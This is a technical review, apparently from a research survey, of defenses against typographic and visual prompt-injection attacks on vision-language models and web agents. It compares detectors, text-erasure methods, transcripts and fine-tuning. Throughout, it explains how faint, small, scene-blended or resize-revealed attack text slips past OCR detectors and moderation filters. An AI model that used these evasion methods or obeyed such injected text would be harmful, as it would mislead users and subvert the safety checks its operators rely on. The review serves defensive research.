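Other checks alter the whole image at random, on the theory that attacks are easily disrupted. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes eight altered copies of an image by rotating it, blurring it or reducing its range of colors. The VLM responds to each copy, and JailGuard treats widely varying responses as a sign of an attack.

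To measure the variation, JailGuard converts each response to a list of numbers and calculates its similarity to all eight. Dividing the eight similarities by their total gives a profile *Q*ᵢ for response *i*. The difference between two profiles is their Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D*(*Q*ᵢ, *Q*ⱼ) = Σₓ *Q*ᵢ(*x*) log(*Q*ᵢ(*x*) / *Q*ⱼ(*x*))

JailGuard raises an alarm if any pair of responses has a divergence of 0.025 or more, or if the model refuses every time. It doesn't determine the right answer.

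The image test used MiniGPT-4, an old model, with 400 attacks and 600 harmless images. JailGuard caught 88.25% of the attacks, and 74.0% of its alarms were correct. That works out to about 124 false alarms, or 21% of the harmless images. If only one image in 100 were an attack, about 96% of the alarms would be false. The results may also somewhat overstate JailGuard's accuracy, because its developers chose the threshold and the mix of alterations using 70% of the same data.

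Half of the attacks in this test contained readable text, but the text was part of a harmful request, not a false label. JailGuard might well miss a false label. If "taxi" is still legible after a slight blur, the model may answer "taxi" for all eight copies, and JailGuard won't detect the attack. The developers tried adaptive attacks only on typed prompts.

Random masking has the same weakness. Sun and colleagues' method blanks out random pixels in copies of an image and takes a vote over the copies. They also tuned patches to withstand the blanking, but these attacks almost never worked. They think this is because it is hard to tune a patch against random changes while also controlling a long written answer. A printed word needs no tuning, so the result is weak evidence about typographic attacks.

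Cropping is more promising against a note at the edge of a picture, because some crops may leave it out. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes a defense called DPS that queries the VLM on three partial views of the image, then has it reconsider the full image with those answers added to the prompt. The full image still contains the attack text, and a word written on the object itself may appear in all three views.

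All of these alterations change the picture as well as the text, so either change could cause a new answer. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, avoided this problem by changing only the words. They tested six VLMs as guards for web agents. Each VLM received the user's instruction and a screenshot, and had to decide whether any text on the page was meant to divert the agent. When a VLM correctly flagged an attack, they replaced the attack text with wording that suited the user's instruction, in the same place and style, and asked the VLM again.

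When the text was made harmless, the VLMs stopped raising the alarm in only 23% (Gemma-3-27B) to 80% (GPT-5.6-luna) of cases. In the rest, the VLM may have been reacting to the look of the added text or to something else on the page. An answer that stays the same after an edit may therefore have come from neither the original words nor the relevant part of the picture.

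## Tests of the tasks that text removal breaks

QuISE lowers accuracy when the answer depends on text in the image, but it has almost no effect on clean photographs with questions that never require reading. Across three models and three sets of these photographs, accuracy stayed the same in eight of the nine combinations and rose by 0.10 points in the other, a difference of one photograph.

### Which tasks need text

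The table sorts some common tasks roughly by how much they depend on text. The questions are made up.

| Task | Example question | What is left without the text |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | What animal is this? | The animal |
| Medical images | Is this the left wrist or the right? | The bones, without the "L" marker |
| Memes | Is this post mocking someone? | The photograph, without the caption |
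| Street signs | How fast can I drive here? | A blank round sign |
| Products | Is this tin soup or peaches? | A plain tin |
| Screenshots | Which button cancels the order? | Two blank buttons |
| Charts | What were sales in 2024? | Bars with no years or amounts |
| Documents | When is the rent due? | A blank page |

Unlike a blank page, an X-ray without its "L" marker doesn't look as if anything is missing, so a model may guess which side is which. In the competition Pei and colleagues describe, the system that erased the label "SEMI-UPRIGHT" also removed the patient's position without leaving an obvious gap. If a moderation system erases the abusive caption from a meme before checking the post, only a harmless photograph remains, which can help the person who posted it avoid detection.

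Blind people's questions fall into several of these categories. In *ROSA*, Maina, Ivetta and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that nearly a quarter of the questions visually impaired people ask about their photographs require reading. In one of their examples, the user asks "What is this item?" about a packet of cilantro. In another, the user wants to know which hot cereal is in a bag. The eight people they interviewed had trouble identifying medicines and sealed supermarket products, which often feel alike and carry no Braille.

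"What is this item?" is almost the same question as the one about the clock with the "taxi" note, but here the written word gives the right answer. A blind user is also unlikely to notice a wrong answer.

These photographs are hard to read even without a defense. In a sample of 1,270 photographs that required reading, nearly 20% had sideways or upside-down text. Maina and colleagues found that such text lowered models' accuracy by about 7.7 points on average. Any loss from text removal would add to that drop.

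### What QuISE costs on reading tasks

Lu and colleagues measured retention on 1,000 clean photographs with questions that require reading, 500 each from the TextVQA and ST-VQA benchmarks. TextVQA gives full credit for an answer that at least three of ten people gave, and partial credit for one that only one or two gave. ST-VQA gives partial credit for near matches, so an answer with one wrong letter out of eight scores 0.875, but an answer less than half right scores zero. Retention here uses the average of the two scores.

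The table compares rules for accepting an edited answer, all with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Recovery rates come from the attacked images and retention from the clean reading tasks:

| Rule | Edited images | Recovery rate (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 | – | 100.00 |
| One edit, with no comparison | 1 | 76.48 | 40.46 |
| At least two of three edits agree | 3 | 76.70 | 76.21 |
| Two edits agree (QuISE) | 2 | 73.85 | 80.49 |
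| All three edits agree | 3 | 72.43 | 83.24 |

Comparing two edits instead of relying on one lowered recovery by 2.6 points but doubled retention. The gain in retention is the main reason to use a consistency check, which did little to prevent new errors on the attacked images. In the example for the break-even rule, QuISE would leave the model with about 64 points on reading tasks instead of 32, which would lower the break-even threshold from about 15% of images attacked to 5.5%.

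With QuISE, the model still lost a fifth of its reading score, because the two edited images sometimes produced the same wrong answer. Requiring a third edit to agree recovered only 2.75 of the 19.51 points lost. If the model guessed independently each time, three wrong guesses would rarely match, and the third edit would have helped much more. The model probably tends to repeat the same wrong answer once the text is gone. It might name the best-known brand that comes in a bottle of that shape, or read another word that QuISE left on the label. If so, more edits of the same kind would help little.

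The 40.46% for a single edit includes cases where no edit took place and the original answer was kept, so it doesn't mean that the model could answer 40% of these questions without text. A detector that missed less text could lower the score for a single edit on this test.

Localized Deletion erases the selected text without comparing answers. It defended slightly better than QuISE, but its retention was 37.0 to 42.0 points lower across the three open models. That puts its retention on Qwen2.5-VL between 38.5% and 43.5%.

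Lu and colleagues included Localized Deletion to show the benefit of replacing text instead of deleting it. But a single edit also replaces the text, and its result of 40.46% falls within the range for deletion. This suggests that the option of returning to the original answer preserves reading. Neither deletion nor a single edit has that option when an edit succeeds. A fairer test of replacement would give deletion the same option, for example by filling the gap in two different ways and comparing the answers.

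### Reading and ignoring text in the same photograph

These tests take their attacked images and reading tasks from different collections, so the scenes differ as well as the questions. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) presents RIO-Bench, a benchmark that avoids this. It pairs each photograph with one question about an object and one about the text, and uses each question with and without attack text added to the image.

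In one object question, the words added to the image are "Remote Control" and the right answer is "computer monitor". In one text question, the model has to read "iMac" despite the added word "dell". A defense that ignores text can answer the object question correctly but still fail the text question.

Waseda and colleagues built the benchmark on TextVQA, whose photographs come from a collection with labelled objects. The labels let them add an object question to each photograph's existing text question, giving 3,166 test photographs. For object questions, most attack words are related to the right answer, and the attack word is always one of the three wrong options in the multiple-choice version. For text questions, a language model wrote a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" where the sign says "Stop".

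The software that added text to RIO-Bench's images never covered the existing text, so the true answer stayed visible. It also kept added answers away from the text that the question was about, because even people might not know which to trust if the two were side by side. RIO-Bench therefore doesn't test cases such as a forged price label stuck over the real one.

The researchers compared three defenses, none of which erases anything from the image. The first is a two-step prompt from Cheng and colleagues, which has the model describe what is visible and then answer from that description. The second fine-tunes the model on 16,000 attacked object questions, which teaches it to ignore text. The third, selective training, uses the same number of examples but splits them equally between object and text questions. Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent, with multiple-choice object questions:

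| Defense | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Two-step prompt | 96.6 | 76.1 | 71.4 | 68.4 |
| Trained to ignore text | 98.4 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| Selective training | 98.0 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

On a test with only object questions, the model trained to ignore text would rank first. But its score on text questions fell, and some other models' scores fell much more. LLaVA-1.5-13B dropped from 54.5% to 15.3% on clean text questions after the same training. In the "iMac" example, a smaller LLaVA model trained this way answered "computer monitor" when it should have read the name.

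Waseda and colleagues also tested the defenses on diagrams, charts, scanned documents and infographics, all without attacks. These scores are again for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Material (benchmark) | No defense | Two-step prompt | Trained to ignore text | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams (AI2D) | 82.9 | 78.7 | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 83.0 | 56.7 | 67.1 | 84.6 |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 94.4 | 56.7 | 91.1 | 94.0 |
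| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 80.2 | 56.3 | 75.9 | 78.9 |

The two-step prompt lowered scores by 38 points on documents and 26 on charts. Part of this drop may come from the answer format, since a long answer based on a description can lose marks even when it contains the right figure. Training the model to ignore text lowered scores by 16 points on charts but only 3 on documents, so what it learned from street scenes and shop fronts affected charts more than documents. Llama-3.2-11B improved on three of the four benchmarks after this training, perhaps because fine-tuning also taught it to give answers in the expected form.

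Actually removing the text would probably reduce performance by more than any of these figures. A model trained to ignore text can still read a document when nothing else is on the page, but it can't read text that the defense has erased.

Selective training did best overall, but some of its scores seem a little too high. Added text should make object questions harder, yet accuracy was 98.5% with added text and 98.0% without it, and reached 99.2% on the hardest attacks. Since the attack word was always a wrong option, the model may have learned to rule out any option it could read in the picture. It would then reject the correct answer for a bakery with "Bakery" over the door. For text questions, the added words were always white with a black outline, which the model could have learned to discount. These shortcuts can't explain all of the improvement, because the model also improved greatly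 on object questions without options.

The results also depend on which part of the model is fine-tuned. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuning only the language model worked almost as well as fine-tuning the whole system. Fine-tuning only the image encoder gave weaker protection and lowered accuracy on clean text questions from 49.5% to 41.7%, probably because the encoder processes the image without the question and cannot use the question to determine whether the text is needed. A defense that erases all text before the model receives the image has the same limitation.

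A small loss of accuracy on clean images can also mean that a defense does very little. Liu and colleagues switched off the attention heads that respond most to lettering in seven VLMs, and accuracy on RIO-Bench's clean images changed by −0.3% to +0.6%. But the average gain on attacked object questions was at most 1.73 points. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 70.1% to 71.7%, whereas selective training raised the same model from 72.4% to 98.7% in Waseda and colleagues' tests.

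### Removing only the relevant text

One way to keep useful text is to erase only the text relevant to the question, as QuISE's selection step does. But when the question is about a sign, this would erase the text on the sign.

Localized Deletion uses the same selection step and always answers from the edited image, so its results show how often selection picks text that users need. Retention was about 40%, and it would have been close to 100% if selection had spared that text. The answer mostly didn't depend on the text that selection does spare, so erasing it would have done little harm anyway.

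The opposite rule would keep relevant text and erase the rest. It would preserve the price on the jar, but also the word "taxi" beside the clock, because that word is relevant to the question of what the object is.

A better rule would depend on where the answer should come from. The system can identify a clock by its shape, so it can erase the note, but it needs the label to identify a plain tin. Selective training suggests that a model can learn something like this distinction, and a defense could use such a model to decide when to erase text. The model would still have to process the unedited image to decide, so the attack text could influence the decision.

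### Passing on a transcript

Another option is to give the model the text separately, as a transcript marked as untrusted. The model can then use the text as information and treat any commands in it as part of the document.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, tested three defenses of this kind on AI agents. Each agent received a user's question about a document and an image of that document carrying an injected command. An attack succeeded only if the agent made the exact software call the attacker wanted. GPT-5-mini did the OCR, and the agent received its transcript together with the original image. The table gives attack success rates over 100 tasks, with four simpler defenses for comparison:

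| Defense | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Prompt to treat text in images as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Prompt to make only calls the user requests | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Halving the resolution and enlarging again | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| Transcript with detected commands left out | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32 | 3 | 16 |
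| Full transcript between "untrusted" notices | 21 | 6 | 5 |

Leaving commands out of the transcript was the weakest of the three transcript defenses, which is unsurprising because the model can still read them in the picture. The full transcript between notices did best on two of the three models, even though it repeated the attacker's command. The labelling may account for much of the benefit, because a prompt to treat text in images as data had a large effect by itself on Claude and Gemini.

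These results don't test text removal, because the attack text stayed legible in the image. The defenses probably also protect less than the results suggest, because Chen and colleagues tuned the attack images on the undefended models and didn't retune them after adding each defense. Almost any change to the input would spoil some of these attacks, as even JPEG compression did. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often the agents still answered the user's question correctly, so the effect of each defense on accuracy is unknown.

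A transcript can also make an attack more effective. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared giving a model a document as page images with giving it only an OCR transcript. The documents contained commands to add a marker to the answer or change its format, and the system prompt told the model that the document was untrusted. Across 89 documents, Qwen3-VL-8B carried out the command in 1.11% of cases with page images, 41.80% with OCR transcripts and 70.96% with the original, error-free text.

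This is likely because the model learned to follow instructions mostly in typed form, and a transcript puts the attacker's words in that form. But the risk varies between models. When Liu and colleagues gave six models the original text, Claude Haiku 5.5 followed these two kinds of command at most 5.11% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed them more than 93% of the time.

Leaving the document as an image doesn't reliably protect the model either. When the command was to replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase, Qwen followed it from page images in 77.96% of cases. On harder questions, whose answers combined two pieces of evidence, Qwen scored 59.22 with typed text and 36.71 with page images, on a scale of 0 to 100 for how well its words matched a reference answer. The other five models scored at least 89% as high with images as with text.

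Neither experiment gave the model both a transcript and a picture with the text erased, which is the combination a removal defense would use. This might work well for the clock, because the transcript would present "taxi" as a written word and the picture would show only a clock. For a chart, the transcript would need to record where each word was, since a list of years and amounts doesn't show which bar each belongs to. It would also need to record the positions of the labels on two buttons. The transcript would still include the forged $4 price on the jar.

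## Studies of text that detectors miss

Removal works on attack text only if the detector marks it. But a missed word does harm only if the model can use it, so counting a detector's misses isn't enough. There are four cases:

| | Detector marks the text | Detector misses the text |
|---|---|---|
| Model can use the text | Removal can work | The attack gets through |
| Model can't use the text | Removal is unnecessary | Nothing happens |

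The top right case is the detector–model gap, which is text that the VLM can use but the detector doesn't mark. Text counts as usable if it can change the VLM's answer, even if the VLM can't transcribe it correctly.

### Why a detector and a model differ

One reason is image size. Many services shrink large images before the model receives them, and detection software may resize the same image differently. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out how four companies' services treat images. They also gave seven models an eye test with random five-character codes, and measured the letter height at which each model read half of the codes correctly. They tested only VLMs, not text detectors. Some of their results:

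| Model and setting | Width at which a 4,000-pixel photo arrives (pixels) | Readable letter height in a 4,096-pixel image (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4,000 | 4 to 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 1,824 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, default | 2,212 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "high" | about 2,300 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "low" | about 1,300 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 4,000 | 9.0 |

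If a detector shrinks a 4,000-pixel photo to 1,000 pixels, letters 12 pixels high become 3 pixels high, and the detector will probably miss them. GPT-6.1 Sol at its default setting receives the letters at full size and can read them. Conversely, a detector that works on the full-size photo could mark letters that Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting usually can't read.

Text detectors and VLMs are also trained differently. Detectors learn from images in which people have outlined the text, so they learn to find what people label as text. VLMs learn from images paired with words, and anything in an image that helps predict those words is useful to them, including a faint watermark or a logo. A detector also draws no box around text that scores just below its cut-off, but a half-legible word can still affect a VLM's answer.

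The simplest remedy for the difference in size is to run the detector on the exact image the model will receive. A defender can shrink the photo to fit the service's limits, cover the text, and send the result. Claude's interface can reject oversized images instead of shrinking them, which would reveal a mistake in the resizing. Gemini is harder to match because Google doesn't publish how many pixels each token covers. This remedy should add little time and few false alarms, but Vohra and Xu didn't test it as a defense.

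The detector also has to check every view the model receives. Cutting photos into up to nine tiles raised the Claude and Gemini models' accuracy on questions about small details by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points, so agents have good reason to zoom in. A detector that checked only the shrunken photo could miss small text that is legible in a tile. Checking the shrunken photo and nine tiles takes ten passes.

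### Measuring the gap

The most useful measure is the detector's recall on successful attacks:

Recall on successful attacks = 100 × N(attack succeeds without the defense and the detector marks its text) / N(attack succeeds without the defense)

To calculate it, a tester runs the undefended model on attacked images, keeps the ones where the attack worked, and counts those in which the detector marked all the attack text. Average recall also includes attacks that never misled the model.

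Suppose a test has 80 images with plain printed notes, which a strong model mostly ignores, and 20 with faint but well-chosen words:

| | Images | Detector marks | Attacks that succeed | Successful attacks marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notes | 80 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Faint words | 20 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 20 | 11 |

Average recall is 90%, but the detector marks only 11 of the 20 successful attacks (55%), so even perfect erasing would leave nine. If attackers noticed this and used only faint words, recall on successful attacks would fall to 3 of 12 (25%). Average recall can also understate the share of successful attacks that the detector catches, if most of the text it misses is text that the model can't read either.

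Most studies of hard-to-detect text have tested a vision-language model or a text detector, but not both on the same attacks. They show where a model is likely to read text that a detector misses, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Faint and small text

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen and colleagues varied the size and contrast of a line of attack text at the top of a document. The table gives success rates in percent, again counting only the exact software call the attacker wanted. The default is text at full contrast, as large as fits on one line:

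| Lettering | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Contrast lowered, level 2 of 5 | 26 | 30 | 82 |
| Contrast lowered, level 3 of 5 | 0 | 13 | 82 |
| Contrast lowered, level 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| 16 pixels high | 24 | 43 | 82 |
| 12 pixels high | 12 | 34 | 71 |
| 8 pixels high | 7 | 5 | 76 |

The faintest text had no effect on Claude or GPT-5.5 but still worked on Gemini 77% of the time. A detector that missed all of it would leave Claude and GPT-5.5 no worse off in this test, but Gemini would be almost as exposed as with no defense. A detector's recall on successful attacks therefore has to be measured separately for each model it protects.

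Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much of this text a detector would find. The zeros for Claude and GPT-5.5 don't prove that those models couldn't read it, because getting a model to make an exact software call is hard. A faint false label might still mislead a model that gets only a rough impression of the word.

GPT-4-turbo, an older model, was also much less affected by text that was hard to see. Nagaraja and colleagues tried five sizes of lettering on it, and the smallest never worked while the largest worked 37.9% of the time. In a separate test, their faintest lettering worked 18% of the time and slightly brighter lettering 64%. Hiding text from people also hid much of it from this model, but the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show that this doesn't hold for every model. Nagaraja and colleagues didn't test a detector either.

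Small changes to an image's pixels can get a VLM to carry out harmful requests written in hard-to-read text. Researchers at Cisco started with 50 harmful requests that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hadn't carried out when the text was tiny, blurred or rotated. After the changes, Claude complied with 28% of the heavily blurred requests and GPT-4o with 16% of the rotated ones. Part of the increase came from fewer refusals rather than better reading. The researchers expect OCR filters to miss such images, but they tested only VLMs.

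One way to detect faint text is contrast reversal, which inverts part of an image before OCR. SnapGuard, a detector for AI agents that browse the web from screenshots, inverts the near-white areas of a page, where pale lettering is hard to extract. It runs OCR on both the original and inverted versions, then searches the combined text for requests for actions such as clicking a link or entering a password. A separate check flags screenshots that look unusually smooth.

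Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, tested the system on 2,185 attack images and 948 harmless ones. F1 is the same measure as the Hmean used for text detectors, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version | Attacks flagged (%) | False alarms (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Without contrast reversal | 57 | 8 | 0.64 |
| Without the smoothness check | 49 | 5 | 0.56 |

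Contrast reversal raised the share of attacks flagged by 9 points and the false alarm rate by 1 point, which is a good trade. The full system took 1.81 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent extracting text. Contrast reversal probably accounts for about half of that time because it adds a second OCR pass.

The full system still missed a third of the attacks. It flagged between 13% and 82% of them, depending on the kind of attack. If one page in 100 contained an attack, about 93% of its alarms would be false. False alarms are a serious problem for SnapGuard because it blocks the whole page, but they would matter less for a removal defense, which would only cover some harmless words.

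Du and colleagues tested detectors but didn't run the attacks on an agent, so their results don't show what share of successful attacks the detectors catch. They added random noise to the screenshots, which hurt the detectors' performance only a little, but they didn't test adaptive attacks.

### Unusual shapes and layered text

Ordinary detectors do worse on unusual lettering, as PP-OCRv6 did on artistic text. *TYPO* (2026) reports that unusual layouts and symbols also weakened a filter built on EasyOCR, though the paper tested the filter on the output of image generators, not on pictures given to a VLM.

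VLMs have trouble with some unusual text too, so the gap doesn't always favor the attacker. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images in which two phrases occupy the same space, one in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. They tested ten people and six VLMs, but no detector. The table shows how often each group read a phrase perfectly, with the range across models and prompts for the VLMs:

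| Image size | Phrase | People (%) | VLMs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Outlined | 99.7 | 80.3 to 99.7 |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded | 96.3 | 0 to 1.0 |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outlined | 0 | 0 |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shaded | 98.7 | 93.7 to 100 |

At the larger size, people could read both phrases, but the models almost never read the shaded one correctly. Telling the models that there were two phrases, and how to find the second, didn't help. They often added a second phrase, but it was usually wrong. If the shaded phrase were attack text that a detector missed, it would probably do no harm at that size, but it would be a threat at the smaller size.

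Text that people can read and models can't is also a problem for moderation. In *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. The images contained slogans, web domains and contact details formed by coarse patterns of light and dark. People's transcriptions scored 98.6 out of 100 for closeness to the true text, while those by Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and a large Qwen model scored between 8.3 and 24.4. The person posting such an image wants people to read the message and the model to miss it, which is the reverse of a typographic attack.

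Peng and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to read such text, and its score rose from 26.5 to 88.6. Text that is harmless to one model may therefore affect its successor, and a new model could read text that an unchanged detector misses. The study tested only VLMs, so it isn't known how much of this text a detector would mark.

A second detector may help with unusual text if it fails on different images from the first. Two detectors with 95% and 90% recall would together find 99.5% of words if their misses were independent, but only 95% if the first found everything the second did. Using both also keeps every false alarm that either one makes, and takes as long as their combined running times unless they run in parallel.

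The SnapGuard results suggest that the second detector should be of a different kind from the first. The smoothness check doesn't read text and takes only 0.02 seconds. Adding it raised the share of attacks flagged from 49% to 66% and false alarms from 5% to 9%. Replacing the OCR program with Qwen3-VL or GPT-4o raised the F1 by just 0.01, at about 16 seconds per image. Du and colleagues didn't combine either model with the OCR program, though.

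The protected VLM can also serve as a check on the detector. If the VLM transcribes a word that has no matching OCR box, the detector probably missed it. QuISE makes this comparison but keeps the original answer when it can't locate the text. A more cautious system could withhold its answer instead. This would need little extra computation in a system that already asks the VLM for a transcript, but it would fail if the VLM left the word out. Lu and colleagues didn't test this approach.

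### Text that blends into the scene

Cao and colleagues tested SceneTAP, whose attack text matches its surroundings, on four VLMs. Averaged over six sets of questions, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 15.8% of the time with no attack, 23.4% with text in the center of the image, and 33.8% with SceneTAP. For three older open models, the averages were 26.0%, 39.6% and 56.6%.

The text also looked more natural, scoring a moderate 4.7 to 6.1 out of 10 across the sets of questions, compared with 0.8 to 3.3 for text in the center. GPT-4o both planned the attacks and rated them, so the scores may be biased toward its own choices.

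Cao and colleagues didn't test a text detector, and text that looks natural to a person isn't necessarily hard to detect. Detectors learn from photographs of ordinary signs and packaging, so they may find a well-drawn false sign as easily as a real one.

QuISE provides indirect evidence that detectors often find attack text, because it can correct an answer only if PP-OCRv6 locates something to edit. On SceneTAP's images, the net gains in accuracy for the three open models equal 63%, 69% and 74% of the errors they made without the defense. PP-OCRv6 must therefore have located text in at least those shares of the error cases. This was almost certainly the attack text, since editing it corrected the answer. Some of the remaining errors had nothing to do with an attack, so PP-OCRv6 probably found the text in a higher share of the successful attacks.

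Detectors therefore seem to miss fairly little of this kind of text, at least when the attacker isn't trying to avoid them. SceneTAP chooses its text to mislead a VLM and look natural, not to evade OCR. Even a detector that found all the text wouldn't show whether it was genuine.

### Text that appears only after resizing

Fine texture can hide large letters, and shrinking a picture removes the texture. In *SemVink* (2025), VLMs recognized at most 5.4% of the words and objects hidden in full-size pictures. When the pictures were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels across, the larger models recognized every hidden word and object. The experiment tested VLMs, not a detector that marks text for removal.

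Peng and colleagues got more varied results on their moderation images. At 40 × 40 pixels, the large Qwen model's score rose from 24.4 to 66.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 18.2 to 44.9, but Claude Opus 5's fell from 22.3 to 11.1 and GPT-6 Astra's from 8.3 to 6.3. Blurring away fine detail also helped a small Qwen model read the text, even when the number of image tokens stayed the same. So defenses that shrink or lightly blur the whole picture, which can make small attack text unreadable, may also reveal large text that the model would otherwise have missed.

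Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured how much shrinking such an attack needs. They counted a success when a VLM didn't recover the hidden instruction from a 512-pixel image but did recover it from a smaller copy. The rates are averages for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash on 300 images:

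| Size of the copy (pixels) | Times smaller | Instruction recovered only from the copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | 1.5 | 5.60 |
| 224 | 2.3 | 6.85 |
| 128 | 4 | 17.68 |
| 64 | 8 | 58.75 |

Services usually shrink images much less than eightfold. Under the rules Vohra and Xu describe, Claude shrinks a 4,000-pixel photo by a factor of about 1.8 and an 8,000-pixel one by about 3.6. If success depends on the degree of shrinking, these attacks would work only about 6% of the time on most ordinary photos, and more often on very large ones. Software that makes thumbnails before calling the model could raise the risk.

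The models also rarely acted on the instructions they recovered. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.7% of cases but took a related action in only 4.0%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.3% and 3.7%. A test that counted every recovered instruction as a successful attack would greatly overstate the success rate.

An attacker may succeed more often by adjusting an image based on the target model's responses. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports 84.5% success on Gemini 2.5 Flash with such a method, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. The study tested only one VLM, which is now old, so it is weaker evidence about current services.

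Checking the image at several sizes is a natural reply. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, compares the text it can read in the 512-pixel image with the text in nine smaller versions. If text that is missing from the large image appears consistently in the small ones, ScaleGuard rejects the image. The researchers tested it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so this experiment covers both a detector and a VLM:

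| Test | Attack images rejected | Successful attacks rejected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of ScaleGuard | 28 of 70 (40%) | 26 of 43 (60%) | 0 of 70 |
| Attacker adapts once | 11 of 40 (28%) | 11 of 17 (65%) | 0 of 40 |

ScaleGuard's recall on successful attacks was much higher than its average recall, because many of the images it accepted contained text that the VLM couldn't recover from the small copy either. In this case, average recall understates how well the detector works.

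The adaptive test was limited because the attacker retrained the image generator only once, using eight images that had evaded ScaleGuard. A persistent attacker could repeat this many times. ScaleGuard raised no false alarms on 70 clean images, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. It also needs ten views of each image, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long that takes. In a related test on 100 images, simpler processing such as light blur, JPEG compression and random masking had almost no effect. The attack succeeded 67% to 69% of the time with these measures and 68% of the time with no defense.

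If a defender knows the size at which the model will receive the image, running the detector at that size should take less computation than checking ten views. Checking several sizes is more useful when the defender doesn't know how the service resizes images, or when an agent can zoom in and out.

### Logos and symbols

Some misleading marks contain no words. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) tested VLMs and CLIP-type models with logos, other graphics, and text that doesn't name the wrong answer. All of these could mislead the models, and combinations of text and graphics caused misclassification rates of nearly 100%. The likely cause is that models learn to associate marks with the things they often appear beside in web images.

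Text detectors aren't designed to mark graphics, so improving their recall on words won't help them detect graphics. A detector can find text that doesn't name the wrong answer, but a selective defense might leave that text in place because it seems irrelevant to the question. Removing all text would avoid this second problem.

A logo detector could serve as the second detector here, but covering every logo would cause errors whenever a user asked which brand a product is. Artifact-aware prompting instructs the VLM to look for suspicious logos as well as text, but Lu and colleagues tested it only on misleading text. Certified masking doesn't need to recognize the mark, so within its limits it protects against a logo on a sticker as it does against a word.
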